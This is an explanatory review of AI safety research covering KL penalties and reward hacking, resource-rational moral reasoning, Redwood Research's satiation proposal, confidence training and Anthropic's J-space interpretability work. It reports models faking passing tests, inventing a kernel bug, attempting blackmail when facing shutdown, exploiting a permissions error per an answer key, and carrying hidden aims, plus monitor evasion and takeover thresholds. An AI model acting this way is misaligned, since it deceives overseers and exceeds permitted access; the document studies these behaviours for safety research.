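Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, log M explained 99.0%, the square root of M 80%, and M itself 57%. When the researchers made the labels noisy, log M did slightly better than its square root. The experiment is strong evidence that the benefit of extra data grows slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

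The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a pool of 8,192 per question, without training any language models against the proxies. For best-of-n sampling, a pool of that size limits the KL divergence to about 8 nats. The theory assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, so it doesn't cover the heavy-tailed errors that can defeat any KL penalty.

### Reward hacking with and without a penalty

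In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing the task. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on programming problems could pass by writing their own test function that always reported success. Without any penalty, the hacking rate, meaning the share of answers with both the fake test and an incorrect solution, reached 49.8%.

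A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but it also prevented most of the useful learning. The penalised model's accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. As in the three-action example, the penalty seems to have discouraged good unusual behaviour along with the exploit.

Other researchers try to keep the reward accurate instead of keeping the model near its starting point. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that exploits often lie on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For instance, a language model judge might give a wrong answer a high score when it has particular formatting, but a low score if that formatting changes slightly. They penalise steep gradients during training, which pushes the model towards flatter regions.

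In one test by Ackermann and colleagues, a small model learned school mathematics from the scores of a slightly larger one. The gradients became steeper when the model began to exploit errors in those scores, and the true reward collapsed. Penalising steep gradients prevented this. They report that the method did better than a KL penalty across their experiments.

Their mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, while language models choose among separate tokens. They also acknowledge that the method may not prevent a model from settling in a region that is flat but wrong. For example, when the cleaning robot covers its camera lens, the camera detects no dirt whatever the cover's exact position, so the exploit is a broad plateau with no sharp peak to avoid.

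Ackermann and colleagues also found that moving the penalty's reference point during training led to flatter regions and a more accurate reward. This gives up part of the original safety argument, because a limit measured from a moving base policy doesn't limit the total distance. If d, the square root of the KL divergence, adds up across rounds of training, as Gao and colleagues assume, four rounds of 5 nats each could take a model 80 nats from where it began.

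### Penalties in current training

Much recent training uses verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty when using these rewards, because the penalty slows training and may not improve results. They warn that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge.

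Developers may drop the penalty without considering safety. *LORE* (2025), a system for judging search results, omits it to avoid restricting the model's exploration too much. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, omits it because the reference model wouldn't fit in the memory of the two available graphics processors.

Some researchers still use the penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes it as a widely adopted defence against reward hacking, though the paper proposes a less restrictive replacement. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for scientific peer review, uses the penalty with λ = 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. In experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard method failed to learn from rare rewards without its penalty. But that penalty measured distance from a recent version of the model, so it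 stabilised training without keeping the model near a trusted starting point.

Where developers do use a penalty with verifiable rewards, it is usually weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives λ = 0.04 as a common value and treats λ = 1 as a stress test. To see from the formula how much the penalty's strength matters, suppose a programming problem is so hard that the base policy solves it honestly once in a billion attempts but cheats successfully once in a million. Passing the tests earns 1 point either way, and failing earns nothing.

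| λ | Equivalent β | Chance of cheating under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 in a million |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 25 | 99.9% |

At 0.04, the penalty barely restrains the model on this problem. On an easier problem, which the base policy solves honestly one time in five, the best policy at the same setting cheats only 5 times in a million. Honest solutions and cheating earn the same reward, so training keeps the ratio between them the same as in the base policy, which solves this problem honestly far more often than it cheats. A weak penalty therefore protects less against cheating on problems at the edge of the model's ability than on problems it can already solve.

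The calculation describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Real training often rescales the rewards, and it can't reinforce a cheat that the model never tries. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* reports that the model exploited its tests reliably once it had discovered how. A low base rate delays that discovery, but longer training and more attempts per problem make it more likely.

### Choosing how much to think

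Under resource rationality, an agent should think only for as long as further thought is worth the effort. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to moral decisions. Contractualism is the view that people who want different things should act on terms they would all accept in a fair negotiation. Holding a real negotiation about every decision is impossible, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to choose among substitutes that take less effort.

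Bringing the affected people together to bargain takes the most effort. Virtual bargaining, in which the system simulates what they would agree to, takes less. The system could also predict what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply an existing rule, which takes the least effort. Someone who wants to borrow a neighbour's ladder can ask her, guess what she would say, or follow the rule against taking other people's things.

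In their formula, the system picks the procedure with the highest expected mutual benefit minus a penalty for the resources it uses. Mutual benefit is the product of everyone's gains. An arrangement that gives two people 3 points each scores 9, so it beats one that gives them 8 and 1, which scores 8 despite its larger total. Suppose the penalty for careful bargaining is 2 points larger than the penalty for following a rule. Bargaining is worth doing if it would raise the expected score from 4 to 9, but not if it would raise it only to 5. The system has to estimate this before bargaining, so it needs some sign of which cases deserve the effort.

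Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. The main test had 240 cases involving AI agents. In the easy half, following a rule and imagining a negotiation led to the same answer. In the hard half, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule. The researchers compared four prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second told the model to follow rules, and the third told it to simulate a negotiation. The fourth told it to choose between rules and negotiation, using negotiation only if the situation was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate.

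The models could follow all of these instructions. With the rule prompt, they used few tokens and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. With the negotiation prompt, they were nearly perfect on both but used the most tokens. When they could choose, they mostly applied rules to the easy cases and negotiated more often in the hard ones, so their accuracy and token use were between those for the other two prompts. The smallest model, o4-mini, gained the most from the prompt that let it choose.

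This is good evidence that a short instruction can steer a model between ways of reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the resulting decisions are right. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves, based on what would benefit everyone involved, and the negotiation prompt asked the models to apply almost the same standard. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one, so a model could also have scored perfectly by noticing how large the benefit was. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, had helped write the cases.

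The hard cases also include conduct that many supervisors would want to forbid. In one, an AI research assistant needs a figure from a colleague's restricted folder to finish a $1 million grant proposal. The colleague is unreachable, but a temporary permissions error lets the assistant open the file. The assistant knows it isn't supposed to, but according to the answer key it should read the file anyway.

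A person in the assistant's position might well be forgiven for doing the same, but an agent that uses security errors whenever it believes the owner would agree is hard to predict, because its behaviour depends on its guess about someone else's wishes. The choosing prompt directs the model away from the rules in unusual, high-stakes cases, where a supervisor would most want to know in advance what the agent will do. Levine and colleagues include consulting real people among their procedures, and they want agents to refuse instructions that would severely harm others. However, the models in the experiment had to answer yes or no and could not choose to wait or ask someone else.

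### Do limited reasoners fail predictably?

The rule-following models made mistakes that an observer could easily foresee, since they refused to break rules even when everyone would have benefited. Other limited reasoners may fail differently each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, while variance measures inconsistency between attempts. The paper uses the term "error-incoherence" for the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose one agent always overestimates a delivery time by 5 minutes, while another is right on average but typically misses by 5 minutes in either direction. Both have an average squared error of 25. A supervisor can correct the first by subtracting 5, but can't predict the second agent's next mistake.

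In an AI system that acts in the world, bias would look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, while failures that come mostly from variance would look more like industrial accidents. The paper takes its name from the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. This result is only suggestive for real agents, whose tasks and training are far more complicated.

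The formula also shows that, in the three-action example, limiting optimisation makes failures rarer but each one harder to foresee. Each use of the exploit counts as an error of 1, and every other action counts as 0. The perfect maximiser takes the exploit every time, so its error is 1 and all of it is bias. The agent with β = 0.5 takes the exploit 7.8% of the time, and about 92% of its much smaller error is variance.

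A supervisor can still plan for failures of this kind. If the attempts are independent, averaging five of the second agent's estimates cuts its expected squared error from 25 to 5, while averaging doesn't reduce the first agent's error. Software can compare several draft answers in the same way before anyone uses them. But an agent that deletes a database can't try again and take the average, so for irreversible actions a low failure rate matters more than the kind of failure.

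Neither bias nor variance is safe in itself. High variance makes a model less likely to carry out a long harmful plan, but also less likely to carry out a long safety procedure. A supervisor who sees inconsistent mistakes can't rule out a consistent bias, because the model's total error can include both.

### Satisfying cheap preferences

Instead of using a KL penalty to discourage an agent from pursuing a reward, developers could give it the reward. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that some unintended preferences are very easy to satisfy. For example, a model might have a preference for a high score from its grader. If it can get one only by cheating, it has a reason to work against its developers.

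The proposal resembles a homeostatic goal, but the developers satisfy a preference the model already has instead of designing one with a set point. Suppose a model values only its score on each task, from 0 to 1, and expects 0.6 from honest work. If tampering with the grader has a 90% chance of earning a score of 1 and a 10% chance of being caught and earning 0, the expected score from tampering is 0.9. If the developers guarantee the model 0.99 as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, tampering is no longer worthwhile.

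Redwood Research describes how developers might find the right reward for a model. They would offer the model a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of whatever it wants most among things that are easy to provide, and adjust the reward until the model had no preference between the two. They would repeat this for different tasks, keep every promise made during the experiments, and then reward the model throughout its use. The reward could be a training signal applied to a copy of the model that nobody deploys.

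A model with only cheap preferences would then try to take control only if it thought its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would pay. That threshold is about 94% if the model is 95% confident in them, and just under 50% if it is 50% confident. The developers' honesty therefore matters as much as the size of the payment, and a model may have trouble trusting people who can control what it believes.

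The post describes several drawbacks. A satisfied model may stop trying after a few failed attempts at a hard problem. Developers could train it to work harder, but that might make it care more about the extra reward and less about the guaranteed one. The model could also have ambitious goals alongside those that are easy to satisfy. If 90% of its unintended motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the first leaves the wish for power as its main remaining unintended motivation, though the model would still risk losing its guaranteed reward if it were caught. Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to restrain systems vastly more powerful than people.

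Satisfying the model could also hide problems. Developers would see fewer natural examples of misbehaviour to learn from, and might dismiss a strange action as a harmless quirk when it was part of something worse. But if pursuing a high score interferes with a model's tendency to help, guaranteeing that score might improve its work, especially on safety research that people find hard to check.

All of this depends on finding out what a model wants, which Redwood Research considers the main obstacle. The post's author tried this informally twice with Claude Opus 4.6, offering it a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of something it might prefer. Both times, the model denied having the kind of hidden preferences the post describes. It chose the donation once, but the author had worded that offer so the donation could not be the worse option. Two conversations can't show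 whether the model has no such preferences, doesn't know about them, or has a reason not to admit them.

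## Tests of uncertainty reduction and attention in language models

For a language model, "reducing uncertainty" can mean three things. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to Portland, and the assistant assigns an 80% probability to the city in Oregon and 20% to the one in Maine. It could ask the user which one they mean, and expected free energy rewards this kind of information gain. It could tell the user that it is 80% sure of Oregon. Or it could become more confident in Oregon without learning anything new. Only the first two plainly help safety, but the third is the easiest to train because it needs no information from outside the model.

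### Training models to be surer

Entropy minimisation rewards a model for concentrating its probability on fewer possible next tokens, whether or not its answers are right. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) describes *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) as the first study of this method in the later stages of language model training, but calls its analysis limited.

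*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding models for confidence raised their scores on five sets of mathematics and science questions, across several model families and sizes. The largest gains came from models that had scored at or near zero because they often failed to follow instructions. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from presenting answers properly, but models that already followed instructions well also improved. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) used self-certainty, a measure of how sharply a model's predictions are concentrated, as the only reward. This training matched GRPO, a standard method that uses correct answers, on mathematics and did about as well or sometimes better on other tasks such as writing code.

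A model can improve without feedback on whether its answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions by sampling from its own probabilities. On 80 of them it gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, and on the other 20 it gives a wrong answer 0.6 and the right one 0.4. It will get 64 right on average. If training moves all the probability on each question to the answer that was already most likely, the model will get 80 right.

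The same training destroys information that could help catch wrong answers. Before training, a supervisor could have caught all 20 questions on which the model favoured a wrong answer by sending every answer with a probability below 0.65 to a person. After training, the model gives every answer with complete confidence, including the 20 wrong ones. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* acknowledges overconfidence as a possible pitfall and addresses it with tests across many datasets and models. Higher accuracy in such tests can't rule out overconfidence, because in this example the two rise together.

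Self-certainty is also a proxy reward, and a model could maximise it by producing the same predictable text whatever the question. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* guards against exploitation by measuring self-certainty "online", using the model as it changes during training. This stops the model from learning to exploit a fixed scorer, but its scores and answers can still become unreliable together. The method depends on confidence indicating correctness, and *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) examines when entropy tracks correct reasoning.

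The paper on self-certainty suggests that such training could let systems keep improving beyond the point where humans can oversee them. That is where using it would be least safe, because nobody could check whether the systems' confidence was justified.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards doesn't encourage accurate confidence either. It rewards a lucky guess as much as a justified answer and penalizes a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) instead train language models to reason about their uncertainty.

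A reward based on the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is highest on average when a model states its real chance of being right. The model states a probability q that its answer is right, and loses (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model loses 0.21 on average by stating 0.7, 0.25 by stating 0.5, and 0.30 by stating 1.

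If this reward is used alone, the model can exploit it by giving a nonsensical answer and stating a confidence of zero, which loses no points. Adding 1 point for a correct answer removes the exploit. A model that reports the true probability p that its answer is right then earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. Nonsense earns nothing and the average reward rises with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right and report its probability.

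Unlike self-certainty training, this kind of training needs the correct answers. It also ensures calibration only on the kinds of questions used in training. A model could learn to accurately estimate its chances of solving a school mathematics problem and still be badly overconfident about whether a user would mind having a file deleted. In the off-switch game, an agent's confidence about what a person wants determines whether it defers to that person.

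### Asking and abstaining

Even a calibrated model needs scoring that favors abstaining when it is unsure. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model should guess even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

An assistant's decision to ask the user a question depends on the same kind of comparison. Suppose booking the wrong Portland would cost the user $300, and answering a question would take a dollar's worth of their time. At 80% confidence, booking at once has an expected cost of $60, so the assistant should ask. If training has made the assistant certain that the user means Oregon, the expected cost is zero by its own estimate, and it will book without asking. Self-certainty training could therefore make a model ask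 less often, even if no one rewarded it for ignoring users.

Abstaining also requires honesty about failure. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a session in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in an operating system's kernel and could not. It decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The model had the information that it had failed, so better calibration alone would not have produced an honest report. One session can't show how often this happens, but it shows why an overseer might want to examine a model's internals as well as its stated confidence.

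### Finding a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues developed a method to test whether language models have anything like a global workspace, a limited-capacity store whose contents are available to many specialised processes at once. People can usually put the contents of this store into words, so the researchers searched for internal states that a model was ready to put into words.

A transformer passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer reads and changes a long list of numbers called the activation. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activation at each layer would affect the final layer, at that position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

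J = average of (change in final activation / change in current activation).

Combining J with the model's rule for turning final activations into words gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. The averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of rates of change like J.

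They define an activation's J-space component as the part that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. Together, the directions can span the whole activation, so the J-space isn't a separate compartment of the network. It is distinctive because only a few of the directions are strongly active at a time.

### What the workspace does

The researchers then replaced one concept with another in the J-space and watched what happened to the model's behaviour, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

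| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | The model thinks of a sport, and the researchers swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It names rugby |
| Deliberate control | The model copies an unrelated sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits | "Orange" appears in the J-space but not in the output |
| Internal reasoning | The model gives the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, with "spider" swapped for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
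| Flexible use | The same swap of one concept for another in prompts that ask different things about it | The expected answer comes first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Selectivity | "Spanish" swapped for "French" while the model works with a Spanish passage | It names French as the language but continues the passage in Spanish |

The table shows that these directions can control behaviour, but other directions might do so equally well. To test this, the researchers split each concept's full representation into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part.

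The last row matters most for oversight. The model evidently used the passage's language in two ways, only one of which went through the J-space. When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position, the model could still classify text, answer multiple-choice questions and extract facts from a passage. The strongest version of this intervention reduced its accuracy on two-step reasoning almost to zero. It did better on mathematics problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because it then had less to hold internally.

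The structure of the network also fits the idea of a workspace. The J-space carried meaningful content from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the layers, and it never explained more than 10% of the variation in the activations. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. Some of the model's attention heads (the units that carry out transformer attention) specialised in passing J-space content to later positions. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of them, the model could report a concept they had planted only 9% of the time, down from 54%.

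### How much of a global workspace is it?

Anthropic invited outside experts to assess the findings. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory call the discovery a landmark but list several differences between the brain and language models. In the brain, loops of activity sustain the workspace's contents, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction and can loop only by writing a token and reading it back. The brain's workspace also shows "ignition", in which one interpretation enters suddenly in an all-or-nothing way. They thought the first draft had not demonstrated this in language models.

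In an added experiment, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about the start of the workspace it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this resembles ignition but still consider it unclear whether the model's capacity limits are like a person's.

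Butlin and colleagues, whose commentary appears in the same collection, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are privileged, meaning that the model can report and reason with them. A stronger claim is that these form a single stream, with shared rules for what enters and what happens next. The strongest is that the stream connects specialised modules, as the brain theory holds. They find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. Gurnee and colleagues agree that they have not shown that separate modules exist, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

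The distinction matters because if there is one stream, an overseer should be able to watch it to see how a plan develops. If there is only a collection of privileged representations with separate mechanisms, understanding how arithmetic appears in the J-space may teach the overseer little about how deception appears there.

The method may also produce some of the pattern it finds. Butlin and colleagues note that because the lens selects directions with large effects on later output, it is less surprising if those directions are unusually influential. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) reach a related conclusion mathematically in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They show that the lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those whose small disturbances grow in a consistent way as they pass through the network. They take no position on whether such features amount to a global workspace.

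Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, criticizes the use of the J-space as a measure of consciousness, which he considers unfalsifiable. In the newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he argues that the researchers dropped most of the requirements for a global workspace except those that naturally come with the ability to report. This is a fair objection to the name but a weaker one to the practical claim, since swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the number of legs in the model's answer, whatever the space is called.

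Replication tests the practical claim better. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues applied the lens to an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and found a weak but positive effect on verbal report. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because they made errors or because the model is weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so those trials don't show that the model reasoned through the step. In Claude, swaps of the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. Nanda is convinced that a space for intermediate results exists but is less sure of its detailed properties.

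### What an overseer could read

The J-space is attractive to an overseer because reading it takes little compute and produces words. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, its J-space contained "leverage", "blackmail", "threat" and "survival". While Opus 4.6 was deciding to plant its false bug, its J-space contained words including "panic" and "fake".

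The lens also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to cater to its reward model's biases and hide that aim. It showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even to unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem, but never showed them in a comparison model without the hidden aim. Nanda was impressed but cautions that such artificial training can leave unusually obvious traces.

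Individual words are ambiguous, however. "Fake" appeared both when Opus 4.6 was inventing a bug and when Opus 4.5 correctly suspected that some search results were a trick. The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, so an overseer can't tell from "fake" alone whether the model is deceiving someone or has noticed someone deceiving it.

Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lens to suggest explanations, not to confirm them. Even a fairly accurate monitor could raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. If one transcript in 1,000 contains deception, and a monitor flags 90% of deceptive transcripts and 2% of the rest, only about 4% of its flags will be correct.

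An overseer who can read a concept in a model also can't tell from that alone whether the concept will affect the model's action. In Zador's terms, the overseer might see what the model knows without learning what it cares about. The researchers forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin answers by choosing options it had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet the model still argued for the forced choice in 88% of cases.

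### What an overseer could change

Editing the J-space can steer a model directly. In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that the situation was artificial. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

An overseer could use this method to find out how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. But the result is hard to interpret. Nanda points out that removing these directions may only stop the model from writing that it suspects a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect. In most of the altered runs, the model refused on ethical grounds to blackmail anyone, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on suspecting a test.

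Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change the contents of the J-space through training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They never trained it on how to continue the tasks, and they didn't ask for reflections when they tested it. If the model reasons with the concepts it is ready to express, changing the reflections it would give should also change how it acts when it isn't asked to reflect.

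Researchers gave the model 27 long transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, asked it for a progress report, and scored its dishonesty from 0 to 1. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the J-space, and removing the directions for such words raised the score back to 0.22. This is good evidence that the new J-space content caused most of the improvement on this test. On a second test, in which the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions raised it only to 0.23. Much of that improvement must therefore have come from changes the researchers did not remove.

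### What could pass outside

The safety argument for selective attention depends on a bottleneck, and the J-space is one for some kinds of reasoning but not for behaviour in general. Claude kept writing Spanish after the researchers overwrote "Spanish" in the J-space, and it broke lines at the right length with no count of characters there. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could also become automatic if training reinforced it enough. An overseer might then see signs of deception while a model was learning to cheat, but no longer see them once cheating had become routine.

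The lens can also miss content that does pass through. It has one direction per token, so a plan whose main idea has no single-token name may show up only as scattered fragments. Because the lens averages over prompts, the effects of an internal state that promotes a word in some contexts and suppresses it in others could largely cancel out. A harmful plan that depended on an unusual trigger might have this form.

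The bottleneck is also wider over a whole task than at any one moment. A person's working memory fades within seconds, but transformer attention lets a model retrieve what it computed at any earlier position. With about 25 active directions at each position, a transcript of 10,000 tokens could contain 250,000 of them in a single layer. An overseer would need software that could search them and recognise a dangerous combination of concepts, even if the concepts never all appeared at the same position.

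## Where the comparison with the brain fails

The brain is the best available example of a capable system that works under tight limits and mostly behaves tolerably. Advocates of brain-inspired safety hope to build some of what makes this possible into machines, but there are several reasons it might not work there.

### Limits that someone can remove

The brain's limits apply without anyone enforcing them. The skull restricts its size, a lifetime restricts how much it can learn, and its energy supply is small. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly twice what an LED bulb uses. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Researchers disagree about how to make this comparison fairly, since hundreds of millions of years of evolution might count as part of the brain's training,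 but the size of an AI system clearly depends on what its owner will pay for.

A designer who wants a limited AI system therefore has to impose the limit and maintain it. Copying makes this harder because, as the AI researchers Baldi and Segerie point out, software can duplicate itself quickly and exactly, and the copies can share what they learn. The agent described earlier considers only 10 options, drawn at random from its base policy, and has about a 1% chance of finding the exploit. If someone runs 100 copies, each stays within its limit, but together they consider 1,000 options and have a 63% chance of finding the exploit. If one copy finds it, the others can then use it too.

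Faster hardware loosens some limits too. An agent with one second to decide can compare ten times as many plans on a chip ten times as fast, so the designer would have to limit computation steps instead of seconds, and count them across all copies of the agent. The agent and its owner may also have incentives to remove the limits. Some developers have already dropped one such limit, the KL penalty, to speed up training or save memory.

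Defenders of limits can reply that people rely on artificial limits all the time. A lorry's speed limiter works if drivers can't easily tamper with it and inspectors check it, and an AI system could have a similar limiter outside its own control. This is a good reply, but the safety would then come from the limiter and the inspectors, so the system wouldn't need to resemble a brain.

The brain's limits also restrain people less than the comparison suggests. Writing lets people store more than they can remember, and organisations let thousands of them work on one problem. Baldi and Segerie list wars, genocides and weapons of mass destruction among the products of human intelligence.

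A brain also learns under its limits, so its shortcuts suit those limits. A model that learned with plenty of computation and then lost nine-tenths of it might stop halfway through a calculation. Its mistakes could be harder to foresee than those of a person in a hurry. Designers could avoid this by training the model under the limit from the start, but the model would be less capable.

### Same answers, different mechanism

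Suppose two children can answer every multiplication question up to 12 × 12. One has memorised the table and the other adds repeatedly. In Marr's terms, they solve the same problem at the computational level but use different procedures at the algorithmic level. A teacher can't tell them apart by their answers until she asks for 13 × 17, which the first child can't answer. In the same way, an AI system and a brain may agree on everything an observer has tested and then differ in an unfamiliar situation, where the observer most needs a good prediction.

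AI and neuroscience were closely linked at first. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logic devices. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, John von Neumann's 1945 paper on the design of digital computers cited only this work. Later advances drew less on the brain. Backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train deep networks, did not come directly from neuroscience. Transformers resemble the brain even less, since they have no internal dynamics and cannot tell time. Zador told Middlebrooks that they are "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI".

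The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, about how neuroscience and AI have diverged and where they might still meet. The magazine suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still offer AI new insights in the long term. A citation analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) found a real and growing connection between the fields. But citations record what researchers read, which is weak evidence of how closely their machines resemble brains.

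Quanta reports that a deep network needs five to eight layers of nodes to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Brains also have neuromodulators, chemicals that spread widely and change how whole networks respond over seconds to minutes. Where a neuron releases them can affect whether a mouse runs or stops. Mac Shine, a systems neurobiologist, told Quanta that nobody would know where to put neuromodulation in a neural network. A network that copied the brain's wiring but not its neuromodulators might lack part of what lets an animal switch goals.

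Yet artificial networks can predict brain activity surprisingly well. Researchers typically present the same sentences to a language model and to people in a brain scanner. They fit a formula that predicts the brain responses from the model's internal activations, then test it on new sentences. In a 2024 preprint, Ev Fedorenko and her team at MIT reported that activity in different networks can resemble activity in other networks and in the brain, which they call universality of representation. Jenelle Feather, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta that today's networks are much more like parts of a real brain than any earlier models were. Shine, however, thinks artificial networks are so different from brains that it makes more sense to treat them as another kind of information-processing object.

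Fedorenko's results and Shine's view can both be right, because a model can predict brain activity without working like a brain. If a brain area responds more strongly to longer sentences, any model whose activations reflect sentence length will predict some of that response. Suppose such a model explains 36% of the variation and sentence length alone explains 30%. The model's other features then add only 6 percentage points.

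Researchers can learn more by changing something inside a network and checking whether its behaviour changes as the theory predicts. The 2026 experiments on Claude's workspace did this. They support the idea that Claude's workspace and the brain's share a function, but not that they share a mechanism, because a transformer lacks the loops of activity that sustain the brain's workspace.

Marr's scheme also assumes that the brain solves information-processing problems. Two neuroscientists and a philosopher debate whether and how it does so in The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026). If the brain doesn't compute, there may be no procedure for engineers to find.

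Some of the safety arguments don't require AI systems and brains to share a mechanism. A quantiliser's guarantee holds whether its base policy comes from a brain or a computer, because the proof uses only probabilities. Researchers can also test whether a network's behaviour depends on a bottleneck without asking whether the brain has one. Differences in mechanism are a much more serious problem for proposals to give AI social instincts. Advocates cite human kindness as evidence that these instincts work, but that evidence applies to AI only if the copied instincts do what the originals do.

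### What other people contribute

Human kindness may not come mainly from the brain. Baldi and Segerie treat human intelligence as dangerous and describe the layers of protection that evolution and society have built around it. They match each layer with an existing or possible protection for AI.

| Layer | Protection against dangerous people | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Innate empathy and reluctance to harm others | Designs with built-in moral tendencies |
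| Parental | Examples, rewards and punishments in childhood | Training on human examples and feedback |
| Constitutional | A few explicit principles, such as the Ten Commandments | A short set of written principles |
| Legal | Detailed laws for each area of life | Detailed rules, retrieved when a request needs them |
| Social | People monitoring one another and expecting explanations | People and AI systems monitoring AI systems |
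| Enforcement | Police and prisons | Isolation, off switches and automatic shutdown |

Only the first layer is present at birth. Baldi and Segerie don't rank the layers, but a sceptic could argue that the later ones account for most of the restraint on people's behaviour. For example, a driver who slows down for a speed camera and speeds up after it has the same brain throughout, so the brain alone can't explain the change.

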